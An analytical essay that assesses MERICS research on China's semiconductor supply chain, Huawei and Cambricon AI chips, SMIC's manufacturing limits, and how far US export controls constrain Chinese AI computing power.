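# MERICS on Chinese semiconductors, AI computing power and export controls

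## How MERICS studies China's place in the chip supply chain

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) is a research institute in Berlin that studies contemporary China. Some of its analysts work on semiconductors, the chips inside phones, cars, weapons and the data centres that train artificial intelligence (AI). China's factories assemble much of the world's electronics, but the country depends on foreign firms for its best chips and for most of the machines that make them. Its government wants to be self-reliant in critical technology. Since 2019 the United States has tightened its export controls on China. These rules require a government licence to sell certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or forbid the sale. MERICS tries to assess how close China is to self-reliance, what the controls achieve and how Europe should respond to both.

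MERICS's *Governance* page names Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, as the institute's sole shareholder. In 2024 the foundation covered 52.6 percent of a budget of about 3.96 million euros, according to MERICS's *Transparency* page. Other money came from German ministries, the European Commission, British government departments and 56 member organisations, 24 of them in the private sector. MERICS states that clients, partners and members have no influence on its results, but governments with an interest in chip policy pay for some of its chip research. The German Foreign Office funded the institute's 2021 study of the supply chain. The German research ministry is giving about 460,000 euros over three years to the China Tech Observatory, which MERICS launched in September 2024 as an online monitor of six technologies (MERICS, 2024).

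On 22 March 2021, China's foreign ministry sanctioned ten Europeans and four European institutions, including MERICS. The heads of other institutes protested in SWP's *Statement by European Research Institute Directors*, which describes the move as retaliation for EU sanctions over human rights abuses in Xinjiang and calls MERICS Europe's largest think tank on China. Beijing later lifted its sanctions on four members of the European Parliament but not on MERICS, Table.Media reported in *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025). Researchers in general now find it harder to get information from China, and MERICS's chip work relies heavily on Chinese policy documents, company statements and the trade press.

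John Lee co-wrote the 2021 study and had moved to East West Futures by the end of 2022. Antonia Hmaidi, who covers semiconductors and data analysis, leads the Observatory. She and Rebecca Arcesati, who works on AI and digital policy, now co-lead a programme. MERICS's *Digital China* page also lists Wendy Chang, a computer scientist, as a senior analyst. Altynay Junusova covers quantum and dual-use technology.

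### From design file to finished chip

Lee wrote the 2021 study, *Mapping China's semiconductor ecosystem in global context*, with Jan-Peter Kleinhans of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank on technology policy, and both institutes published it. Lee and Kleinhans (2021) divide chipmaking into eight production steps. Three are processes (design, fabrication, and assembly, test and packaging) and five are inputs to those processes.

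Design comes first, and adds about half of a chip's value. Engineers work out the circuits and hand a file to a factory, or "fab". The file suits only one manufacturer's process node, which is a generation of chip manufacturing. Nodes are named in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a more advanced process. If engineers lay out a chip for the 5nm process of the Taiwanese company TSMC, they must redo most of the work before Samsung can make it. Designers need software to draw, simulate and check circuits with billions of parts. Three vendors (Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor, the last now part of Siemens) take around 70 percent of world revenue from this software. Designers also need intellectual property, meaning licensed blocks of ready-made circuitry, such as a memory interface or a whole processor core.

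Fabrication puts the circuits onto a wafer, a thin disc usually made of silicon. This can take more than 1,000 operations, about 50 types of machine and up to 400 chemicals and materials, some so pure that suppliers measure contaminants in parts per trillion. Equipment, chemicals and wafers are the remaining three inputs. A cutting-edge fab costs around 20 billion dollars, 80 percent of which goes on equipment. Many chip designers own no fab and use a foundry, a company such as TSMC or China's SMIC that makes chips to other firms' designs. In the last step, called assembly, test and packaging, a plant cuts up the wafer, tests the individual chips and encloses them.

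### The nine criteria

For each step Lee and Kleinhans ask who dominates the market, how hard it is to enter, what the Chinese government has tried, where Chinese firms stand and whether they could catch up within five to ten years. Then they rate how much the step matters to a government, any government, along three dimensions with three criteria each:

- Competitiveness: revenue capture (how much money a dominant firm makes), barriers to entry, and spillover benefits (whether skill in this step helps other steps or industries).
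- National security: espionage risk, military utility, and chokepoint.
- Resilience: concentrated point of failure (whether one earthquake or political crisis could stop supply worldwide), spillover damage, and replicability (what it would take to rebuild the step elsewhere).

The ratings run from low through moderate and substantial to high.

A chokepoint is a production step held by so few firms or countries that their governments can cut others off. It matters which countries hold it. Chinese fabs depend almost wholly on foreign wafers, so wafers are in principle a substantial chokepoint, but the dominant suppliers are Japanese, Taiwanese and Korean, and Washington had not used wafers in its rivalry with China. The United States also wanted to hold back Huawei's chip designers, but design skills are spread across many firms and countries and are hard to restrict. Kleinhans and Lee explain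 in *Mapping China’s place in the global semiconductor industry* that the controls therefore targeted design software and manufacturing equipment, which designers and fabs cannot do without.

On the grid's criteria, equipment matters to governments mainly because it is a chokepoint. A handful of American, Japanese and Dutch firms control the market, and one or two of them often dominate a given type of machine. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. In mid-2020 a former director in China's industry ministry estimated that the country imported 90 percent of its chipmaking equipment. The other criteria would give a government little reason for concern. Revenue capture is relatively low, and equipment poses no direct espionage risk and has no immediate military use. Barriers to entry are substantial: suppliers typically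 spend 11 to 16 percent of revenue on research and have worked with the same fabs for decades, and ASML relies on more than 5,000 suppliers of its own.

Washington may therefore cut off Chinese fabs that rely on American machines. Fabs that use Chinese machines instead produce more faulty chips and cannot compete abroad, even in mature-node chips, which are made with older processes for cars, machines and appliances. A domestic equipment industry would solve this problem, so Lee and Kleinhans expect the high barriers to lead Beijing to keep funding one. Unlike chemicals, equipment stays in use after a fab buys it to build or upgrade, so a ban presumably affects new production lines well before old ones.

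Packaging also captures little revenue, but barriers to entry are only moderate, the machines are cheaper and the work needs a lot of labour. Chinese firms raised their share of the world market from 5 percent in 2012 to 20 percent in 2019, and three of the six largest companies were Chinese. Much of that growth came from takeovers. In 2015 the Big Fund, China's state investment fund for chips, helped the packaging company JCET buy the world's fourth-largest packaging firm, in Singapore, for 780 million dollars. Espionage risk is high, mainly for China's customers rather than China, because a saboteur can tamper with a chip more easily at this stage than during design or fabrication.

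China's strength in packaging doesn't give it much of a chokepoint either. Other countries could rebuild packaging capacity fairly easily, and Chinese firms need foreign business. Tongfu, one of the largest, earned about half its revenue from American customers. TSMC leads in advanced packaging, which is growing in importance.

### China's chances of catching up

Lee and Kleinhans judged each step's prospects over the following five to ten years, counting from 2021.

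| Production step | Judgement in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Design | The best chance of any step of competing at the global frontier |
| Design software | Unlikely to serve the most advanced chips; gains in simpler designs if Washington cuts off the American vendors |
| Intellectual property | "Nearly impossible" to compete in all or most categories; better prospects with RISC-V, an open processor architecture |
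| Fabrication | "Nearly impossible" to compete with the leading foundries; near-certain growth in mature-node chips; better odds in memory |
| Equipment | "Nearly impossible" to do without American machines this decade; large-scale production possible in some categories |
| Chemicals | Unlikely to break into materials for the most advanced fabs; growth where purity matters less |
| Wafers | Mostly lower-end silicon wafers for domestic customers; better prospects in silicon carbide and gallium nitride |
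| Assembly, test and packaging | Already competitive; could slip as the work comes to need more capital and know-how |

The fabrication chapter has held up only in part. It said that the lack of EUV machines severely limited SMIC's chances of selling 7nm chips, but SMIC has since made such chips for Huawei. The equipment rating is easier to check against numbers. In 2019, Chinese equipment vendors held less than 2 percent of the world market in every major category outside packaging and test, and in early 2021 they met under 8 percent of Chinese demand.

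CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has since compared world market shares in 2019 and 2024. The Chinese share rose nine percentage points to 11 percent in dry etching machines, which carve the printed pattern into the wafer. In deposition, which lays down thin films of material, it rose from 2 to 7 percent, but it was below 1 percent in atomic layer deposition, the most demanding kind. Chinese firms made almost no progress in lithography. In 2021 the Chinese manufacturer SMEE hoped to have a machine for 28nm chips on sale by the end of the year, but by 2024 it had only 4 percent of the market for i-line tools, an old type used for older chips.

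The 2025 edition of the China Tech Observatory gives the same 11 percent for etching. But MERICS's *Semiconductors* page notes that a fab's machines are not easily interchangeable, and that Chinese machines often cannot replace foreign ones. CSET also warns against judging technical ability by market share. Its data do not record where a machine was sold, so the gains may mostly reflect Chinese fabs buying from Chinese suppliers.

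Inside China the shift is larger, though estimates of its size differ. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* reports that domestic suppliers' share rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 23.2 percent in 2025. China's industry association puts the 2025 figure at 35 percent, up ten points from the year before, according to van Gerven (2026), in *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*. The two estimates probably count different things, and the association has an interest in reporting progress. Van Gerven also mentions reports that Beijing now approves fab expansions only if at least half of the new equipment is Chinese. If so, part of the rise reflects what fabs must buy more than what they would choose.

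CSET thinks the export controls almost certainly added to demand for Chinese machines, but Beijing had set out to replace foreign equipment long before the controls. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2015 Chinese roadmap that called for half of all process equipment for 90–32nm chips to be Chinese-made before 2020.

So the 2021 rating has held up, but it was fairly safe. To prove it wrong, China would have to replace dozens of types of American machines by the end of the decade, and even Yole forecasts a domestic share of 39 percent in 2030. Fabs could also replace American machines with Japanese or Dutch ones, but these figures would not show that. A surprise would most likely come in lithography. In September 2025 SMIC began testing a Chinese machine that uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV), the generation before EUV. The 2026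 edition of MERICS's *Semiconductors* page calls this potentially an important step, but adds that moving from testing to volume production can take years.

Lee and Kleinhans's assessment changed little when they returned to the subject after the joint project with MERICS. In *China Semiconductor Observatory*, Kleinhans and Lee (2022) name mature-node fabrication, packaging and chip design as China's strengths. They list cutting-edge fabrication, design software and equipment as weaknesses likely to last until 2030.

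The grid gives no criterion more weight than another, which is the harder problem for a policymaker. Packaging, for example, rates high on espionage risk and low on revenue, so a security official will conclude that it should be done at home, and a chip company that it should be done wherever labour is cheap. Lee and Kleinhans leave such trade-offs "for the reader to decide". They also set no numerical thresholds, and their ratings are slightly inconsistent. Packaging's spillover benefits are "moderate" in the chapter on method and "low" in the chapter on packaging. They rank one concern above the rest only in prose, where they conclude that national security outweighs everything else for China in design software and equipment.

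### The US controls from 2019 to 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most of the American controls. It added Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates to the Entity List, effective 16 May 2019. Firms need a licence to sell controlled goods to the foreign organisations on this list. (The MERICS timeline wrongly dates the listing to January 2019.) A foundry in Taiwan could still use American machines to make Huawei's chips, so in May 2020 the bureau widened the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends controls to some goods made abroad with US technology. The new version covered certain foreign-made items if the seller knew they were going to Huawei or its listed affiliates (Bureau of Industry and Security 2020). The bureau added SMIC to the Entity List that December, with a presumption of refusing licences for items needed only for chips at 10nm or below.

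All of these measures singled out companies, whereas the rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the rules' three layers in order: the advanced chips used for AI, the software and machines for making such chips, and the components for building such machines. Lee and Kleinhans anticipated the need for the third layer in 2021, when they predicted that Chinese equipment makers would try to buy parts, such as German lenses and lasers, where they could not buy whole machines.

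A year later, on 17 October 2023, the bureau tightened the rules because it had concluded that China could still buy chips that trained AI models almost as well as the best ones. It changed the test for which chips are controlled, restricted more equipment and listed more firms, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The bureau issued the 2022 and 2023 rules in a form that let it enforce them before public comment had closed, partly to stop Chinese buyers from stockpiling, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

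Another big package of controls followed on 2 December 2024, late in President Biden's term. It covered 24 more types of manufacturing equipment and three software tools, and put 140 more Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). It also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data quickly, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains. Washington was now treating one kind of memory as a chokepoint in its own right, whereas the 2021 grid has no separate place for memory. The grid's fabrication ratings concern logic chips, which compute, and memory appears mainly as a field where Chinese firms had better prospects than elsewhere in advanced fabrication.

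## China's AI chips and what still limits them

MERICS uses "self-reliance" to mean Beijing's goal of making critical technology without depending on foreign suppliers. For AI, the goal extends well beyond chips. *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025) describes a "stack" with chips at the bottom, the software frameworks developers use to build models in the middle, and models and their applications on top. China would need its own version of each layer to be safe from sanctions. Official documents used to call for international cooperation on AI, but in April 2025 Xi Jinping urged a nationwide effort to build an "independent and controllable" ecosystem.

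At the chip layer, engineers have to design a chip, a foundry has to make it in large numbers, and developers have to be able to run their models on it without much trouble. Chinese firms design AI chips fairly well. Huawei designed one for phones in 2017 and one for servers in 2018, and chips from Cambricon, Moore Threads and Kunlun can also run a full version of DeepSeek's language model. The designers still depend on Western design software and the processor architecture of the British firm ARM, but MERICS sees the worst problems in manufacturing and in the software that developers need.

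### State support and the Big Fund

Chang and colleagues find that the state supports chips most heavily because they need the most capital and Washington can withhold them. The leading software frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, are American but open source, so export controls can't easily restrict them. Beijing leaves large companies such as Baidu and Huawei to develop Chinese alternatives. Model developers get even less direct help. They benefit from a home market closed to foreign chatbots, and many local governments offer vouchers that typically cover 20 to 50 percent of the cost of renting computing power. Shenzhen, the most generous city, spends at most 500 million yuan a year on the vouchers.

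The Big Fund is much larger. Its first round, from 2014 to 2019, had 139 billion yuan. The second had 204 billion, and a third of 340 billion followed in 2024. MERICS puts the total at more than 686 billion yuan (87.5 billion euros) on its *Semiconductors* page. The timeline on that page lists the last two rounds as 2 trillion and 3.4 trillion yuan, but the euro amounts beside them show that both figures are ten times too high.

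The fund's second round was meant for the production steps where China is weak, but much of the money in each of the first two rounds went to fabs. Chang and colleagues call the results mixed. Tsinghua Unigroup, a prominent chip company that the fund had backed, collapsed. SMIC and the memory maker YMTC benefited most from the programme and now lead their fields in China.

### Huawei's "national team"

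In Chinese industrial policy, a national team is a group of companies that work on one technology under the guidance of a large firm. Hmaidi (2024) argues in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* that Huawei leads such a team in semiconductors and hides the extent of its role. A University of California institute published her brief in a joint series with MERICS.

Much of Hmaidi's case rests on investments. Huawei set up an investment arm, Hubble, in 2019, and in 2021 Hubble invested in 28 semiconductor companies. MERICS has since counted 97 companies in Hubble's portfolio. Several of them supplied parts for the Mate 60 Pro, the 2023 phone whose main chip SMIC made at 7nm. An investment group owned by the city of Shenzhen also bought into three chip manufacturers, each of which makes a type of chip Huawei needs. Hmaidi adds that Huawei was building or supporting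 five fabs under other companies' names and moving into lithography. Hubble bought into a maker of light sources in 2021, and Huawei registered a patent for an EUV light source in 2022. Huawei reportedly received 215 billion yuan from the central and Shenzhen governments from 2021 on, more than the second round of the Big Fund.

This evidence is uneven. Investments and patents can be traced publicly, but a stake in a supplier doesn't mean that Huawei directs it. The most important claims come from the press. Bloomberg is the main source for the report that top officials ordered Huawei to lead the team, and the claims about hidden fabs come from technology news sites. Hmaidi writes that outsiders do not know who does what, and she could not establish whether SMIC or Huawei owned the fab that made the phone's chip. She explains that companies on the Entity List have good reason to conceal their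 progress. That is plausible, but it makes her argument hard to disprove, because silence from Huawei would fit it as well as an announcement would.

Other researchers describe a similar arrangement. According to CSIS, the government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and the equipment makers AMEC and Naura at the centre of a self-reliance initiative in March 2023, with Huawei effectively in charge. The consultancy Sinolytics reports that the government allocates scarce manufacturing capacity and gives Huawei priority over Cambricon and Moore Threads. Officials may therefore lead more than Hmaidi's title suggests. American Affairs identifies Vice Premier Ding as the most senior official overseeing chip policy. Huawei's privileged access seems well supported, but there seems to be less evidence that it commands the rest of the industry.

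Chang and colleagues write that Huawei has access to up to 70 percent of SMIC's capacity, presumably meaning its 7nm capacity. They cite Hmaidi's brief, but the figure does not appear in the edition that the University of California published, so it is best treated as a rough estimate of unknown origin.

### Making the Ascend chips

Huawei's AI processors for servers are called Ascend. TSMC made the original Ascend 910 until the US rules of 2019 and 2020 stopped it. In 2022 Huawei redesigned the chip as the 910B so that SMIC could make it.

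Without EUV machines, SMIC makes its 7nm chips by multiple patterning, which means printing a single layer in several passes on a DUV machine. Every extra pass takes time, and a slight misalignment between passes can ruin the chip. MERICS's *Export control breach reveals China’s continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors*, written soon after the American controls of December 2024, cites reports that as many as 80 percent of SMIC's 7nm chips were faulty. The 910B outperforms the 910 but has fewer cores on a larger piece of silicon, which Chang and colleagues take as another sign of production problems.

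Then, in late 2024, a chip made by TSMC turned up inside a 910B. Huawei had allegedly ordered it through a Chinese company that was not under restrictions. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that government sources told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of the 910B's logic dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) and that Huawei had all of them. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, this stockpile carried Huawei through 2024 and 2025. A large part of the 910B supply was therefore Taiwanese, which made the chip weaker evidence than it had seemed that China could manufacture AI chips for itself. In 2024, MERICS rightly treated the find as a sign of SMIC's weakness as well as a hole in the controls. Oddly, its 2025 report refers only to "credible rumors" of the breach, which MERICS had earlier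 called clear.

That report also compares the 910B with Nvidia's A100, which it dates to 2019, but Nvidia launched the A100 in May 2020. The error slightly exaggerates Huawei's lag, since on paper the 910B matched a chip two years older, not three.

The later 910C consists of two 910B dies in one package. This doubles the silicon without requiring SMIC to make smaller transistors, but it moves part of the difficulty to advanced packaging. China's large packaging industry mostly does simpler work, so its plants have to adapt. CSIS's industry sources estimate that roughly 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging. At that rate, two million dies, enough for a million 910Cs, would yield about 750,000 working chips.

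### Memory, links and software

An AI processor spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, especially with large language models, so high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is as necessary as the processor itself. In mid-2025 China could not yet source HBM domestically, and Huawei had reportedly stockpiled a large amount from South Korea before the controls took effect. Chang and colleagues write that Huawei was developing its own with "memory chipmaker Tongfu Microelectronics", but Tongfu is a packaging company, as their diagram of the production steps shows. It can stack the memory dies for HBM, but another company has to make them, and the report cites only trial production of HBM2, an old generation.

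CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has signalled that it wants to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips* (December 2025), Chang explained that Chinese manufacturers were considering using large quantities of DDR5 in the meantime, an ordinary, slower memory that they can make themselves. This is a stopgap because DDR5 would supply data to the processor more slowly.

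Developers also need fast connections between chips, because large models run on many processors that constantly exchange results and sit idle when the connection is slow. Chang and colleagues regard easy linking, even between servers, as a major reason for Nvidia's lead. Huawei connects more chips to compensate. In 2025, Chinese hardware makers already offered machines that rivalled Nvidia's by using significantly more processors and more electricity, which is cheap and plentiful in China. But processors are in short supply, and using more of them in each system adds to the demand on SMIC.

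The last bottleneck is software. Developers have written most AI models so far with CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, which includes ready-made solutions to common problems. Moore Threads offers a compatibility layer that lets CUDA code run on its own chips, but the layer needs constant updating as Nvidia changes CUDA, and it will always be less efficient than software built for the chip. Huawei built its own alternative to CUDA, called CANN. In mid-2025 its Ascend chips still crashed at random without recovering, and Huawei kept changing CANN, so a model written for the 910B would need significant rework to run on a later Ascend. DeepSeek judged the 910C inadequate for training.

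MindSpore, Huawei's own framework for building models, had not caught on either. In April 2025, a search for MindSpore on Gitee, the Chinese code-sharing site where Huawei hosts it, returned 684 results, compared with more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow. Search results are a crude measure of use, but the difference is large. Huawei has hedged by adding support for Ascend chips to both American frameworks.

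The software problem has eased since then, at least for running finished models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (October 2025) reported that strong Chinese models had begun to run on Ascend and Cambricon chips, and that developers had started to train some models on domestic chips too. Training is harder because a run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and a crash can wipe out days of work rather than one answer to a user.

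### Cambricon and the July 2025 prediction

In July 2025 Chang and colleagues predicted that other Chinese designers were "unlikely to emerge as real competitors" to Huawei. Several could design a competitive chip, but all needed SMIC's 7nm production lines, where Huawei had an advantage. Some would probably turn to niche markets.

Five months later Chang called Cambricon "an emerging competitor" and mentioned reported deals with Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance, two of China's largest buyers of computing power. Cambricon took in 4.6 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, according to TrendForce. Bloomberg's sources, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*, said the company planned to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than triple the 142,000 expected for 2025.

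MERICS's prediction failed within half a year, but its reasoning was mostly sound. Cambricon's main chip, the Siyuan 590, is made with the same SMIC process as Huawei's. Only about 20 percent of the company's chips worked, according to TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*, and it was also short of memory. TrendForce expected that large-scale production of the next model, the 690, might slip to the second half of 2026. However, MERICS underestimated demand. Once Beijing pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, Huawei could not supply all of them, and buyers had reason to take whatever a second supplier could deliver. Cambricon can be a real competitor for customers even while SMIC gives Huawei priority.

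### The Ascend line at the end of 2026

Huawei has since moved on to the Ascend 950. On 30 November 2026 it began selling computing on clusters of these chips to customers abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The system can join up to 8,192 chips into one logical machine. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that a demonstration system for October had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, and that Huawei's own connection protocol cuts the delay of a single hop between chips tenfold, from two microseconds to 200 nanoseconds. Futurum Group's *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership* gives a roughly 500-fold cut in transit time. The two figures can't measure the same thing, and neither measures how quickly the system trains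 a model.

The next generation, the Ascend 960, will come in two versions. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved the training version forward by three quarters of a year. It is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, 2.4 times that of the 950, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026). Huawei now uses its own memory, though it still trails Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Huawei can get this memory in volume, the 2025 judgement that China cannot source HBM at home is out of date. The specifications don't show whether it can, and "in-house" may refer more to who designed the memory than to who manufactures it.

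MERICS forecast in 2024 that SMIC would stay at 7nm until at least 2026, because it was unlikely to make 5nm chips at scale. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that SMIC, its rival Hua Hong and several fabs linked to Huawei are expanding or preparing production at the seven- or even five-nanometre "performance level". That wording doesn't specify which process they use, so the forecast may well have held.

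Production volume is growing. Analysts expected SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below to rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. As few as 20,000 a month might yield several million AI chips a year, so SemiAnalysis predicted that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend by the end of 2025. MERICS disagreed in December 2025, arguing that all Chinese designers depended on SMIC, that projected output was a fraction of domestic demand, and that production would probably stay constrained. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand, so MERICS was right about the shortage. It is less clear whether SMIC or the memory supply is the cause, and SemiAnalysis could still be right about SMIC.

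### The Tau Scaling Law

On 25 May 2026, Huawei announced what it calls the Tau Scaling Law at an engineering conference, according to Wang's *Tau Scaling Law* (2026), though MERICS dates the announcement to June. Tau is the time signals take to travel between transistors, the tiny switches on a chip. Manufacturers have traditionally improved chips by shrinking the transistors. Huawei proposes to shorten the signals' travel time instead, partly by stacking circuits in layers, and expects to match the performance of 1.4nm chips by 2031, according to Caixin's *Huawei’s Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026).

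MERICS's *Europe China 360°* (2026) plays down Huawei's "law". Stacking and system-level design are already common at TSMC and elsewhere, so the "law" is mostly a new name for existing practice and a signal of Huawei's ambitions. TSMC expects to start 1.4nm production by 2028, which would leave Huawei three years behind even if it kept to its schedule, and experts doubt that it can. In *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026), the chip analyst Hutcheson also finds "little new" in the idea. Futurum Group expects the full architecture to reach data-centre chips only around 2030, so the benefits for AI are some way off.

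The evidence does not fully support MERICS's further conclusion that Huawei does not expect China to have EUV machines before 2031. A company under sanctions would plan for a future without EUV even if it thought the machines might arrive sooner, and Huawei has itself invested in lithography. MERICS's point that the plan relies heavily on cooperation is better supported. Design software, manufacturing processes and connection protocols would all have to change together, which is easier for a company with Huawei's position in the Chinese supply chain than for an ordinary chip designer. Huawei would still benefit from EUV machines because the same techniques would work better with them.

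## Whether export controls hold back China's AI computing

Huawei has found ways to design around the machines it cannot buy, but that does not settle whether the controls slow Chinese AI as a whole. MERICS thinks they do, with reservations. Chang and colleagues do not set out a formal argument, but their case rests on four premises:

- Chinese developers are short of advanced chips.
- Chinese manufacturers cannot fill the gap soon.
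- The controls leak.
- The controls strengthen Beijing's resolve to replace foreign suppliers.

All four premises can be true together, although the leaks and China's resolve might suggest that the controls fail. Leaks ease a shortage without ending it if demand exceeds what gets through. China needs years to turn its resolve into working factories, so the controls can leave it with less compute (computing power for training and running AI models) now and a stronger chip industry later. Whether that trade-off suits the US government depends on the size of each effect.

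### A shortage alongside idle data centres

Chang and colleagues write that Nvidia sold more than a million H20s in China in 2024, while Huawei sold only 200,000 AI chips despite charging less. The H20 is a weakened processor that US rules then allowed Nvidia to sell in China. Their source is a Reuters story from May 2024, so the figures can't be full-year counts and are probably forecasts. They suggest that Chinese buyers preferred Nvidia's chips, but don't show how many more chips those buyers wanted.

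Prices are better evidence of a shortage. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's much stronger H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China. That was about three times the price a year earlier, according to a single unnamed source in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export rules, with a combined list price above 35 billion dollars. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

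DeepSeek is also the usual counterexample. It said it had used only 2,048 Nvidia H800s to train a model that rivalled far more expensive ones. But Washington allowed H800 exports to China until October 2023, and DeepSeek reportedly had 10,000 older A100s. Other estimates of its stock are much higher. The company's success shows that good engineering can stretch a limited supply of chips, but leaves open what DeepSeek could have done under the later, tighter rules.

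Running a model for many users also takes a lot of chips. In February 2025 the Chinese testing group SuperCLUE tested 18 platforms offering DeepSeek's R1 model and found long waits, answers that broke off and questions that went unanswered. The American firms Perplexity and together.ai did best, which Chang and colleagues attribute to their access to cutting-edge chips. That is probably part of the explanation, but R1 was only a month old and Chinese hosts were rushing to offer it, so inexperience and a surge of users could have produced similar results.

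The same MERICS report says that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing capacity stood unused, a figure from a March 2025 article in *MIT Technology Review*. Chang and colleagues blame the hype around language models, which led companies and local governments to invest wastefully.

Idle capacity and a shortage can exist together because computing power is not interchangeable. A company training a large model needs thousands of good, well-connected chips in one place, so a data centre with a few hundred weaker chips in an inland province is of little use to it. Local governments' computing vouchers lower the price, but they cannot turn scattered machines into a training cluster. Hangzhou covers 20 to 30 percent of an eligible contract, up to 8 million yuan per company a year, and Shenzhen covers up to 60 percent for startups. These discounts may fill some empty data centres with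 smaller jobs.

### How much China can make for itself

McGuire estimates total computing power by multiplying the number of chips a company makes by the performance of each. He generously assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's total computing power falls from about 5 percent of Nvidia's to 4 percent and then 2 percent, because Nvidia is improving its chips faster and also making more of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* for the research group Epoch AI, similarly put Huawei's total at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and expect the controls to keep Huawei from catching up by 2030.

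These ratios compare Huawei with Nvidia, which supplies most of the world, so they show the gap between the two companies better than they show China's unmet demand. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that China would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. It averaged two forecasts of Huawei's production and treated the result as the whole country's, partly because it assumed that Huawei would use all the available high-bandwidth memory. Cambricon plans to make 500,000 chips in the same year, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption, so the estimate may well be too low. CNAS also warns that output could be significantly higher if China solves its memory problem.

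McGuire's view of Huawei's schedule is also out of date. He expected Huawei to release nothing stronger than the H200 before the last quarter of 2027, when the Ascend 960 was originally due. Huawei now plans to launch the chip earlier, but that does not show it can make the chip in large numbers. The premise that domestic output cannot fill the gap soon still looks sound, though CFR and CNAS both draw on SemiAnalysis for Huawei's production and could share its errors.

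### How much gets around the controls

Chang and colleagues write that many Chinese companies still use restricted American chips that they stockpiled before the controls or rent through cloud providers, and that "in some cases" they obtain smuggled ones. Renting was mostly legal because the rules covered where chips were sent and mostly did not cover remote use. President Biden's AI Diffusion framework of January 2025 would have capped exports to many other countries, partly because officials believed that some of them passed chips on to China. The Trump administration repealed it within months.

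By late 2026, outside estimates of the leaks were far larger than MERICS's wording suggests. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, found that Chinese customs recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysian customs recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also used trade statistics and put the value of the leaked chips at 11 billion dollars or more for 2026 alone. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At a rough 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, that would be about a million chips.

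Trade records can't prove this by themselves. Two countries' figures rarely match, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues reasonably infer from the machines' average price of 350,000 to 450,000 dollars that many of them hold AI chips. But SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind its estimate, so outsiders cannot easily check the total.

Rented chips may matter as much as smuggled ones. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, puts China's remote access at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This second-hand forecast is useful only for its order of magnitude. Grunewald estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI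 compute. If he is right, MERICS was correct that the controls leak but gave little idea of how much.

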